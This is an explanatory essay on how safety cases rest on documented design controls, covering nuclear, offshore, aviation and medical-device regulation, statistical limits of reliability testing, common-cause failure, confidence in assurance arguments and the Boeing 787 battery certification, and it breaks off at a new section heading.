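# Safety cases that rely on documented design controls: what evidence of adequacy survives external scrutiny

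## What a safety case claims and what a documented control proves

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write one, and a regulator examines it. Makers of airliners and medical devices submit files that differ in form but serve much the same purpose, and developers of advanced AI have recently begun to adopt the method.

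Much of the evidence in a safety case records which protective features the engineers included, which standards they followed, and who checked the drawings and when. This design record can be entirely accurate without showing that the protection would work when needed. Safety engineers have long disputed how much to rely on such records, and the question matters in practice because regulators and boards of directors often have little other evidence when they make decisions.

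### Claims, arguments, evidence, assumptions

*Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about safety that the operator undertakes to show is true. One of ONR's examples is that nuclear fuel remains an intact barrier to the release of radioactive fission products in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. The argument connects the claim to the evidence. The evidence consists of facts, such as calculations, test results, operating experience, reports that validate the computer codes, and data on how reliably people carry out their tasks.

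Assumptions are things the writer takes as true without proving them, such as that staff will inspect a certain weld every two years. ONR expects the operator to state the key assumptions, give their basis and show how sensitive the conclusion is to them. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and a full case for a nuclear plant fills many documents under one overall safety report.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough. This conclusion about an outcome distinguishes a safety case from a collection of certificates. That a design follows a standard, or that engineers used the best available tests, can serve as a premise, but the writer must still explain why this makes the system safe enough. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades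 them. In Britain, the law also requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the effort of reducing them further would be out of proportion to the gain.

### From nuclear licensing to offshore oil

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act, under which ONR still licenses sites, dates from the same year. Licence condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, condition 14 requires arrangements for producing such cases, and condition 15 requires their periodic review. According to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, most licence conditions set a goal and leave the means to the operator.

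The older approach in energy, petrochemicals and transport was to write specific design rules and check that companies obeyed them. Buhl and colleagues report that, after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

The best-known example comes from offshore oil. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and 1992 regulations made this law. Cullen later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where he said that such rules ought to make everyone involved "think as actively as they can to reduce risks." ONR still quotes those words to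 its inspectors.

The founders of the method hoped that writing the argument would make people look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. This does not always happen. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which the document is only a formality to approve a decision already made. They warn of this danger for AI in particular, now that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their policies for managing the risks of their models.

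### The airliner version: severity, probability and the fault tree

The maker of a new airliner must show the regulator that the aircraft's systems comply with section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way to do this. Engineers first list the possible "failure conditions", then rank them by the severity of their effects. Conditions with more severe effects must be less likely to occur.

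| Failure condition | Effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
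| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

An "extremely improbable" condition is also defined in words as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. The corresponding probability is far too low for any test programme to confirm, so it has to come from analysis.

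Its origin is humbler than its precision suggests. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. That left one in ten million for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that no aircraft had more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

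10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Two of the three inputs were round-number guesses. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed using the full method, which combines numbers with engineering judgement, have had an acceptable service record. It also warns applicants that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

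A system safety assessment is the maker's analysis showing that failures are as rare as their severity requires. It covers failure conditions and their causes, combinations of failures, failures that nobody would notice, mistakes in the requirements or the design, and foreseeable errors by pilots and mechanics. It must also cover the warnings the crew would receive and the effects of failures on the aircraft in each phase of flight. The maker must justify its method, assumptions and data.

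The calculation often uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one bad event and works down through the component failures that would cause it. If either of two failures would be enough to cause the event, the analyst adds their probabilities as an approximation. If both must happen together, the analyst multiplies them. Suppose a backup device can fail silently, but inspections are frequent enough to keep the chance that it has already failed at one in a thousand. If the main device fails once in a million flight hours, the chance of losing both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion per hour. The FAA uses these same figures to show how two modestly reliable devices can together satisfy the catastrophic limit.

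Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the chance of both only if the failures are independent. If a single leak can disable both devices, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of such a leak, which may be thousands of times higher than the product. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and, with narrow exceptions, it does not allow any single failure to lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

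Crew response and complex software also enter the assessment without a measured probability. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error. The maker must instead check that pilots will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. If the task does not overload them, the analysis may then assume that they respond. Exhaustive testing of complex software is often impossible, so the maker may instead rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm, and the evidence it produces is largely a record of how people worked.

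### Two meanings of "design control"

In general use, a design control is a feature or rule that designers build into a system to prevent a hazard or limit its effects, such as a backup pump, a wall between two cable runs, a warning light, or a limit on how many hours a part may fly. In US medical-device regulation, the term has meant the documented procedures that govern the design work.

For almost three decades, from June 1997, section 820.30 of title 21 of the federal regulations set out those procedures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design controls* (2014) required manufacturers to plan the design, record the requirements ("design input") and specifications ("design output"), hold formal reviews that included someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review, and control every later change. It also required verification, which confirms that the output meets the input,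 and validation, which confirms that the device suits its users' needs and intended uses. Validation had to include tests of production units under actual or simulated conditions of use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) uses a car to illustrate the difference between verification and validation. Engineers verify fuel efficiency by showing in road tests that the design achieves the specified miles per gallon. They validate it when a representative sample of drivers has used production cars and judged the efficiency adequate. In a training talk, FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, FDA official Joseph Tartal defines verification as "I made the product correctly" and validation as "I made the correct product".

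The manufacturer kept the results in a design history file, whose stated purpose was to show that the design followed the approved plan and the regulation. A complete file therefore proved that the company had carried out the steps. The device's safety depended on the quality of the validation and risk analysis in the file.

A new rule took effect on 2 February 2026. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), section 820.30 is empty and marked "reserved", and section 820.10(c) refers manufacturers to clause 7.3 of ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a page of questions and answers, describes the old and new requirements as "substantially similar" overall. Two changes matter to outside reviewers. Risk management now applies throughout design, whereas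 the old section mentioned risk analysis only once, under validation and "where appropriate". FDA inspectors may also now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule let companies withhold.

The two studies that Tartal cites as proof that design requirements matter don't show whether the procedures made devices safer. The first, an FDA study of recalls in the mid-1980s, found poor design among the causes before Congress authorised the procedures in 1990. The second, from the mid-2000s, found the same thing after the procedures had been compulsory for years. Poor design therefore persisted, but telling whether the rule reduced it would require the rate of design-related recalls before and after the rule took effect.

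### Compliance, adequacy and a relief valve

A control is compliant when it meets a written requirement, standard or procedure, and adequate when it can keep the risk within the stated limit in real use.

A steel tank designed for a pressure of 10 bar, about ten times that of the atmosphere, holds a liquid under nitrogen gas. A regulator admits the nitrogen from a supply line at 20 bar. If the regulator sticks open, 400 kilograms an hour can enter until the tank bursts. The engineers therefore fit a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at 10 bar and can release 500 kilograms an hour. The safety case claims that the pressure will never exceed what the tank can bear. The argument is that gas can leave faster than it can enter. The evidence is a sizing calculation, the valve's certificate and an inspector's signature. The case assumes that the supply line never exceeds 20 bar and that nothing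 except incoming nitrogen raises the pressure.

The plant can prove compliance in an afternoon. The order specified a valve of this type, opening pressure and capacity, and the certificate matches the order. Adequacy takes four questions:

1. Was the hazard identified?
2. Would the control, as specified, suffice?
3. Was it built as specified?
4. Does it still work in service?

Suppose the liquid reacts with a common cleaning agent and gives off gas at 2,000 kilograms an hour, and nobody thought of this. The valve is then far too small, and the file doesn't mention the danger. The hazard analysis, which lists the ways harm could occur, shows which hazards its writers identified. To find the ones they missed, a reviewer needs information from outside the analysis, such as the accident history of similar plants or the work of a second team that starts without seeing the first analysis.

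Now suppose the hazard is on the list, but the supply line actually runs at 30 bar. The flow through a stuck regulator rises roughly in proportion to the supply pressure, to about 600 kilograms an hour, and the valve can release only 500. Every certificate is still true, but the valve's certificate supplies only one number in the sizing calculation. Judging whether the valve is sufficient requires the full calculation with its assumptions or, better still, a test at full flow.

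A fitter may also install a valve that looks identical but opens at 16 bar, or leave the shipping plug in the outlet. Delivery papers, serial numbers, inspection reports and the test before start-up help show whether the valve was installed correctly. Compliance records are strongest as evidence for this question, because it asks only whether the installation matches the specification, although a signature is weaker evidence than a test.

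Years later, deposits may have stuck the valve shut, or a mechanic may have closed the pipe beneath it for maintenance and forgotten to reopen it. Only test results, maintenance logs, modification records and incident reports can reveal this, not the original design file. According to ONR, a typical symptom of a deficient case is that it describes an ageing plant as it was when built. Charles Haddon-Cave found the same fault in the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. ONR expects operators to review each case at least every ten years, including the actual condition of the equipment.

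The same questions fit the other industries, whose documents have different names.

| Question | Pressure vessel | Airliner | Medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identified? | Hazard analysis | Functional hazard assessment (the ranked list of failure conditions) | Risk management records, design input |
| Control sufficient as specified? | Sizing calculation, full-flow test | Fault tree; ground, flight and simulator tests | Design validation |
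| Built as specified? | Delivery papers, inspection, start-up test | Verification records, appraisal of the installation | Design verification, transfer to production |
| Still working in service? | Valve tests, maintenance and modification logs | Scheduled checks for hidden failures, service experience | Complaints, servicing records, design changes |

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, maintain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident of a modern aircraft has been caused by a failure to build a system to its safety requirements. They argue that developers made their mistakes earlier, when establishing that the requirements covered all the hazards. The claim is sweeping, and it leaves out wear and maintenance because the process they describe ends when the aircraft enters service. If the claim is even roughly right, reviewers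 least need to check whether a system was built to its requirements, which is the best-documented part of the work.

Complying with a standard is still good evidence that a control will work when the hazard and setting match those the standard was written for, since it may draw on decades of accidents. The FAA relies on such reasoning for evacuation slides and emergency lighting. Too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate its probability, so the agency exempts this equipment from the usual analysis and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. Compliance is weaker evidence the more the setting differs from the one the standard was written for, and an entirely new kind of system may have no such standard.

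Outsiders ask the four questions at different times and with different powers. A regulator usually reads the case before operation begins and can withhold permission. An accident inquiry comes afterwards and can examine the wreckage and question witnesses. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents. An independent reviewer, such as an academic or a specialist institute, generally sees only what the developer agrees to show.

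## What argument and statistics can establish before an accident

A regulator deciding whether a new system may operate has test results, calculations and an argument, but no operating history to check them against. The mathematical limits on what this evidence can prove are severe for very rare failures, which is partly why safety cases rely so heavily on design records.

### Hours without a failure

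Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which shrinks as λ grows, so a clean run counts against high failure rates. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. Solving

e^(−λt) = 0.05

gives λ = 2.996/t. After t hours without a failure, then, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/t. A thousand clean hours show only that the system fails no more than about once in 333 hours. The airliner limit for catastrophic failure conditions, one in a billion per hour, would take three billion clean hours, or some 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running day and night the test would last 340 years, and a single failure along the way would lengthen it by more than half.

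Two papers calculated the limits of testing as evidence of software reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Observing its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies on test. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run without failure. They found only a 50% chance that it would run for the same length of time again without failing, so even a billion hours without failure would leave a 50% chance of failure in the next billion.

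Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve this problem. Testing finds frequent faults first, and the rarer ones left take longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, in which case the failure-free hours from before the repair are poor evidence about the program that will run.

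Testing is more practical for protection systems, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, which act only on demand. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 3/n on the probability of failure per demand after n demands without a failure, so supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 simulated demands, which is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini reported that British nuclear guidelines never assumed safety-critical software to be better than this. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, they noted that the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, had to fail no more than once in a billion demands.

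Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The two authors pointed out that the doubt is then about the test equipment, including the software that decides whether each answer was correct. The simulated demands must also resemble the real ones in kind and frequency.

### What reviewers already believe

By the time engineers test flight software, they have reviewed the requirements, analysed the code and followed a strict process, so reviewers may reasonably think the program is probably sound. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with the test results, but people can rarely justify a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate.

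In conservative Bayesian inference, reviewers state only the beliefs they have strong evidence for. The method then searches every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst result (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

Suppose reviewers have confidence p that the program contains no critical fault and will not guess how bad things are otherwise. After t clean hours, the chance of surviving another s hours is

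[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(t+s))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λt)]

where λ is the failure rate if there is a fault. The worst λ is low enough for the fault to have probably escaped the test and high enough for it to strike soon afterwards. Using that value gives these upper limits:

| Initial confidence that there is no critical fault | Chance of failure in the next t hours | In the next 10t hours | Over a very long service life |
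|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.7% | 1% |

By comparison, for a reviewer with no prior opinion, the chance of failure in the next t hours was 50%. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give a rule of thumb that reviewers who are 95% sure there are no critical faults can expect ten times as many hours without failure as they have already seen. They add that nobody needs assurance for the fleet's whole life on the first day. Around 10,000 hours of testing might cover the first few aircraft for the first few months, and experience in service would then support each extension.

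The last column is less reassuring because, over a long service life, the limit returns to the reviewers' initial doubt and the test contributes almost nothing. A 5% doubt is not absurdly large for this purpose. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even a rate of one in a billion per hour means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But the reviewers must have good grounds for their 95% confidence.

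Much of the evidence for that figure is the design record, but a good development process supports it less strongly than it appears to. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all n of its previous projects. If we start with no knowledge of how often the method succeeds, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing, and a 95% chance of success requires eighteen successes in a row. A project counts as a success only if the product met its reliability target, which nobody can know until the product has been in service for a very long time. In 2011 they complained that the profession still did not collect the relevant data, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program turned out to be false.

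The problem is worse for machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby write in their paper on AI assurance that engineers lack a detailed understanding of how a learned model works, and such an understanding would normally justify a strong prior.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and shows that more failure-free tests can eventually lower a cautious reviewer's confidence if successes may come in streaks and the other evidence is weak. This happens because a long streak is also consistent with a system that is slightly less reliable than required.

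### Two channels and a shared cause

Engineers can also calculate very small probabilities by combining larger ones in a fault tree. For example, a reactor might have two shutdown channels, either of which can stop it, and each might fail once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 100 million demands.

Now suppose that common causes, such as a flood or the same wrong setting, account for 5% of each channel's failures. Shared causes then defeat the pair in

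0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1/200,000

of demands. Independent double failures add about one in 110 million, which hardly matters. The result is some 500 times worse than the first answer, although every figure for the individual channels is unchanged. Engineers call the 5% a beta factor. The nuclear industry led the work on such models, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace its first guideline to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

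A third identical channel would barely help if the same 5% of failures disabled all three. To bring the probability of a shared failure down to one in 100 million demands, shared causes must account for no more than one channel failure in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this from records takes about 30,000 failures of a channel, none of them shared. At one failure per 10,000 demands, collecting those failures would take 300 million demands, the same number needed to test the pair directly. The fault tree saves testing only if someone can justify independence without relying on failure records.

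Butler and Finelli made this argument for software in general. They imagined a system in which three separately written programs vote on each output. The system receives one input a second, and each program is wrong on one input in a million. If the programs err independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Programs that fail together once in ten million hours would probably show no joint failure in a century of testing, so even a long trial could not establish that they err independently.

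There is good reason to expect joint failures because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explained. If one programmer's program fails on an input, the next programmer's is more likely to fail on it too. Knight and Leveson's experiment on independently written programs is consistent with this pattern.

The assumption that channels fail independently is easier to defend for physical breakdowns. Butler and Finelli accept it for components with separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding from their surroundings. An outsider can inspect all of these protections. Reviewers of a fault tree should probably check them before component failure rates, since doubling both channels' failure rates makes the probability calculated under independence four times worse, while the 5% shared cause made it 500 times worse.

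### Defeaters and the signed checklist

If neither testing nor multiplication can prove the claim alone, reviewers have to judge the argument that connects the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call their method for this Assurance 2.0, after the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Under this method, reviewers should accept a case only when they are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a case "indefeasible", a term from the theory of knowledge. Some doubts may remain, as long as the case's writers have identified them and shown that they would not change the decision.

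Reviewers can test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. In the nitrogen tank example, the relief valve can release 500 kilograms an hour. A reviewer might object that gas can enter at 600, a rebutting defeater that would make the claim of sufficient capacity false. Or the reviewer might object that the workshop measured the valve with a faulty gauge, an undercutting defeater that would remove the support for the claim without showing it to be false. The writers must answer each objection, change the design or the case, or record a residual risk for the decision-maker to accept. Searching for defeaters is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

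Each step from smaller claims to a larger one should also be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. Where a step needs a further condition, the writers state it as a "side-claim". An argument that the tank is safe because the engineers have controlled hazards A, B and C needs the side-claim that there are no other hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means. Their example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11). The counts covered only planes that had survived, so they did not show that the fuselage most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were fewer holes, because planes with heavy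 damage there had failed to return.

To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures. One, which came out of wartime codebreaking by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is one, its logarithm is zero, and the evidence confirms nothing.

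Take a checklist on which an engineer has signed every item to show that the design followed the standard. The signatures establish that someone signed. The claim that matters is that the control is adequate. Suppose reviewers start out 90% confident of that, and compare the checklist with a realistic test at full load. The figures are invented:

| Evidence | Probability if adequate | Probability if inadequate | Ratio | New confidence |
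|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete signed checklist | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 90.7% |
| Checklist incomplete | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 64% |
| Passes full-load test | 95% | 5% | 19 | 99.4% |

A complete checklist barely raises reviewers' confidence that a design is adequate, because teams with inadequate designs usually finish their paperwork too. An incomplete checklist is much stronger evidence of a problem, which suggests using compliance records mainly to screen out bad cases. The engineers' signature would be stronger evidence if they often refused to give it. If they refused to sign for half of all inadequate designs, a complete checklist would raise confidence to nearly 95%. Reviewers can ask how often engineers have refused to sign.

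A second checklist from the same department would add even less than the first, because anyone who had seen the first would expect it. Bloomfield and Rushby show that further evidence helps most when it would be surprising given only the earlier evidence but unsurprising if the claim is true. After a series of successful tests, they would look for a different kind of evidence, such as that from analysing the program's code without running it.

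### A single number for confidence

Some researchers have proposed methods for calculating a single figure for confidence in a whole safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, examined twelve of them. The inventors had usually supported their methods with an illustrative example that gave a plausible result, rather than an experiment or a historical study. When Graydon and Holloway altered those examples, the methods gave implausible results.

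In one example Graydon and Holloway examined, a system was argued to be safe because its engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When they cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. Methods that average confidence have another problem, which is that splitting a claim can raise the result without new evidence. Two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each still rated at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

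Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, answer that these methods use probability to settle questions that logic should settle. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound and calculate confidence only if it is. Reviewers would therefore reject the case with the hopeless hazard list before calculating confidence. The new formula also multiplies by confidence in the list, giving 76.5% when that confidence is 85%. On splitting a test campaign, Bloomfield and Rushby reply that each part deserves less confidence than the whole, so an honest assessor would lower the ratings.

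They also no longer recommend their own earlier method for general use, because it multiplied confidence in all the claims and always gave a very low result for a large case. For example, fifty independent claims at 99% confidence each give about 60% overall.

The reply deals with the counterexamples, but the result still depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement. If they wrongly believe that the hazard list is complete and enter 99.9%, the new formula returns 89.9% with no indication of the error.

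Bloomfield and Rushby give an example on each side of the broader dispute over whether numbers help decision-makers at all. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious worries about seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the words "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) propose a compromise in which reviewers use vague but meaningful terms and software combines them by rules that users can inspect. They attribute the limited use of numerical methods to problems including subjectivity, interpretation and trust.

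The best reason for using numbers may be that they expose overconfidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk when the safety case itself might be wrong:

risk = P(case right) × risk if right + P(case wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose a case claims a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, reviewers are 99% sure of it, and the rate would be one in 100,000 if the case were wrong. The overall rate is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the claim. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the case, so improving the components would barely change it. Littlewood and Strigini made the related point in 2011 that using probabilities is beneficial if it reveals, before a system enters service, that there is little ground for confidence.

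None of these inputs is an objective measurement, so the figures are safest for comparing two arguments or finding the weakest part of one. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, leaves practitioners to set those thresholds according to the system and the risk of deploying it.

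### The hazard that is not on the list

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* describes the reasoning that most safety arguments share: the team looked adequately for hazards and made every hazard it found acceptable, so all the hazards are acceptable. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, as an accident from an unlisted hazard would show. Changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" would make the conclusion follow strictly, but Graydon says this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction", because the uncertainty would then be in the premise.

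Assurance 2.0 makes that premise explicit as a side-claim that reviewers can challenge, but it can't establish whether the premise is true. Testing can reveal an unexpected hazard only if the tests happen to include the conditions that produce it.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Their own confirmation measure shows why the strength of this evidence is uncertain, since a diligent team that missed a hazard would leave almost the same record as one that missed nothing. The record's value as evidence depends on how often such teams miss something important. That figure has to come from comparing real hazard lists with what later went wrong, because it can't be deduced from the file.

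## Approved assessments that failed in new aircraft: the 787 battery and the 737 MAX

Outsiders can rarely compare a hazard list with what later went wrong, because most assessments stay in company files and most systems don't fail. Two exceptions are the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, and the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Boeing had prepared safety assessments for both, and the FAA's certification process had accepted them. Regulators grounded both aircraft within two years of their first commercial flights, and investigators then read the certification documents alongside the physical evidence.

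### Two battery failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. It came from the lithium-ion battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. A mechanic saw flames at the front of the battery case, and one firefighter suffered minor injuries. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing through 32,000 feet when its main battery, the same model, failed. The pilots landed at Takamatsu, where everyone left by the emergency slides and four passengers suffered minor injuries. The FAA grounded the American 787 fleet the same day.

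The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) and the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) examined how the 787 battery was approved. Both traced the failure to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells. The cell went into thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure, and the heat spread to other cells. The Japanese investigators could not establish what had caused the short circuit.

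In 2006, before Boeing built the 787, FAA engineers wrote that lithium-ion batteries were significantly more prone to thermal runaway than older types. In 2007 the agency issued nine special conditions for the aircraft's batteries. The second required the design to rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.

Boeing's hazard assessment listed two failure conditions for the 787 battery. It rated smoke with fire as catastrophic, with a limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours, and smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of one per 10 million. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, and it required several protections against overcharging. It expected an internal short circuit to make one cell release smoke, which the ventilation system could remove.

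Boeing put the rate of such releases at about one in 10 million flight hours. Both batteries failed before the whole fleet had flown 52,000 hours. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of events in that time was

52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052.

For rare, independent events, the chance of two or more is roughly half the square of the expected number. Here, that chance is about 1 in 74,000. Each aircraft carries two of these batteries, and if Boeing's figure applied to each one separately, the chance would still be only about 1 in 19,000. So the estimate was almost certainly wrong, although this calculation doesn't identify which step in Boeing's reasoning was at fault.

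### A failure rate borrowed from industrial cells

GS Yuasa, the battery's Japanese manufacturer, had no service record for the new cells, so it used the record of about 14,000 large industrial cells it had already sold, none of which had failed. It calculated a failure rate from that record at 60% confidence and adjusted the result for cell size.

This is the rule of three with 60% confidence instead of 95%, which lowers the limit from 3/t to about 0.92/t and made the estimate 3.3 times lower. That explains little of the error, since the 95% limit would still have been only one release of smoke in about 3 million hours, while the fleet had one in every 26,000 hours.

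The bigger weakness was the assumption that cells in an aircraft would fail no more often than cells in industrial equipment. The two types had a similar structure but not identical ingredients. The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's method was normal practice for parts that work under similar conditions, but it found no documented comparison of the conditions, so the industrial cells' clean record had not been shown to apply to the 787. For instance, only the aircraft cells go through repeated changes of altitude, which could cause kinds of failure never seen in the industrial cells.

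### The nail test

A second assumption, that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others, mattered even more because fire was rated catastrophic. GS Yuasa had tested this in November 2006 by driving a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged prototype battery. The pierced cell released smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent.

Boeing relied heavily on this 2006 result. It presented the result to the FAA at a briefing, and the Japan Transport Safety Board reports that this is why the later certification tests did not include an internal short circuit. The companies told the NTSB that they had run other nail tests on batteries, but no records of those tests were available.

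In the aircraft, a ground wire connects the battery's metal box to the airframe, but GS Yuasa had left it out of the 2006 test. The Japanese investigators repeated the experiment on three batteries, two with the wire and one without. With the wire in place, the pierced cell swelled, melted the plastic around it and touched a metal brace bar attached to the box, which completed an electrical circuit. In one test, about 940 amperes were flowing through the wire 34 seconds after the nail went in, and the temperature inside the cell soon reached about 950 °C. Electric arcs between the cell and the bar added to the heat, and the neighbouring cells failed too. Without the wire there was no such circuit, and the damage stayed in one cell.

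The NTSB ran a further test with UL, an American testing company. Together with the Japanese results, it shows that temperature mattered as well.

| Test | Battery box grounded? | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About that of the equipment bay in flight (10–15 °C) | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30 °C | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 30 °C | Yes |
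| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 70 °C | Yes |
| NTSB and UL | No | 70 °C | Yes |

The two tests at 30 °C support the Japanese finding that the missing wire made the original test unrepresentative. But the failure also spread without the wire at 70 °C, the highest temperature at which Boeing allowed the battery to operate. The original test might therefore have exposed the problem in 2006 if it had included the wire or been run at 70 °C. Each row covers only one battery, so the results can't show how often a failure would spread.

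The NTSB also objected that GS Yuasa had not repeated the test on several batteries and that the prototype differed from the battery installed in the aircraft. Its third objection was that none of the later qualification tests forced a cell into thermal runaway to see what would happen to the rest. In 2009, one cell in a battery vented during a laboratory test of the whole electrical system, and the damage did not spread. The NTSB did not accept this as confirmation because the engineers had designed that test for another purpose.

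GS Yuasa's 2006 result was real, and neither inquiry disputed it, but it came from a battery installed differently from the one that would be used in the aircraft.

### The assumption nobody wrote down

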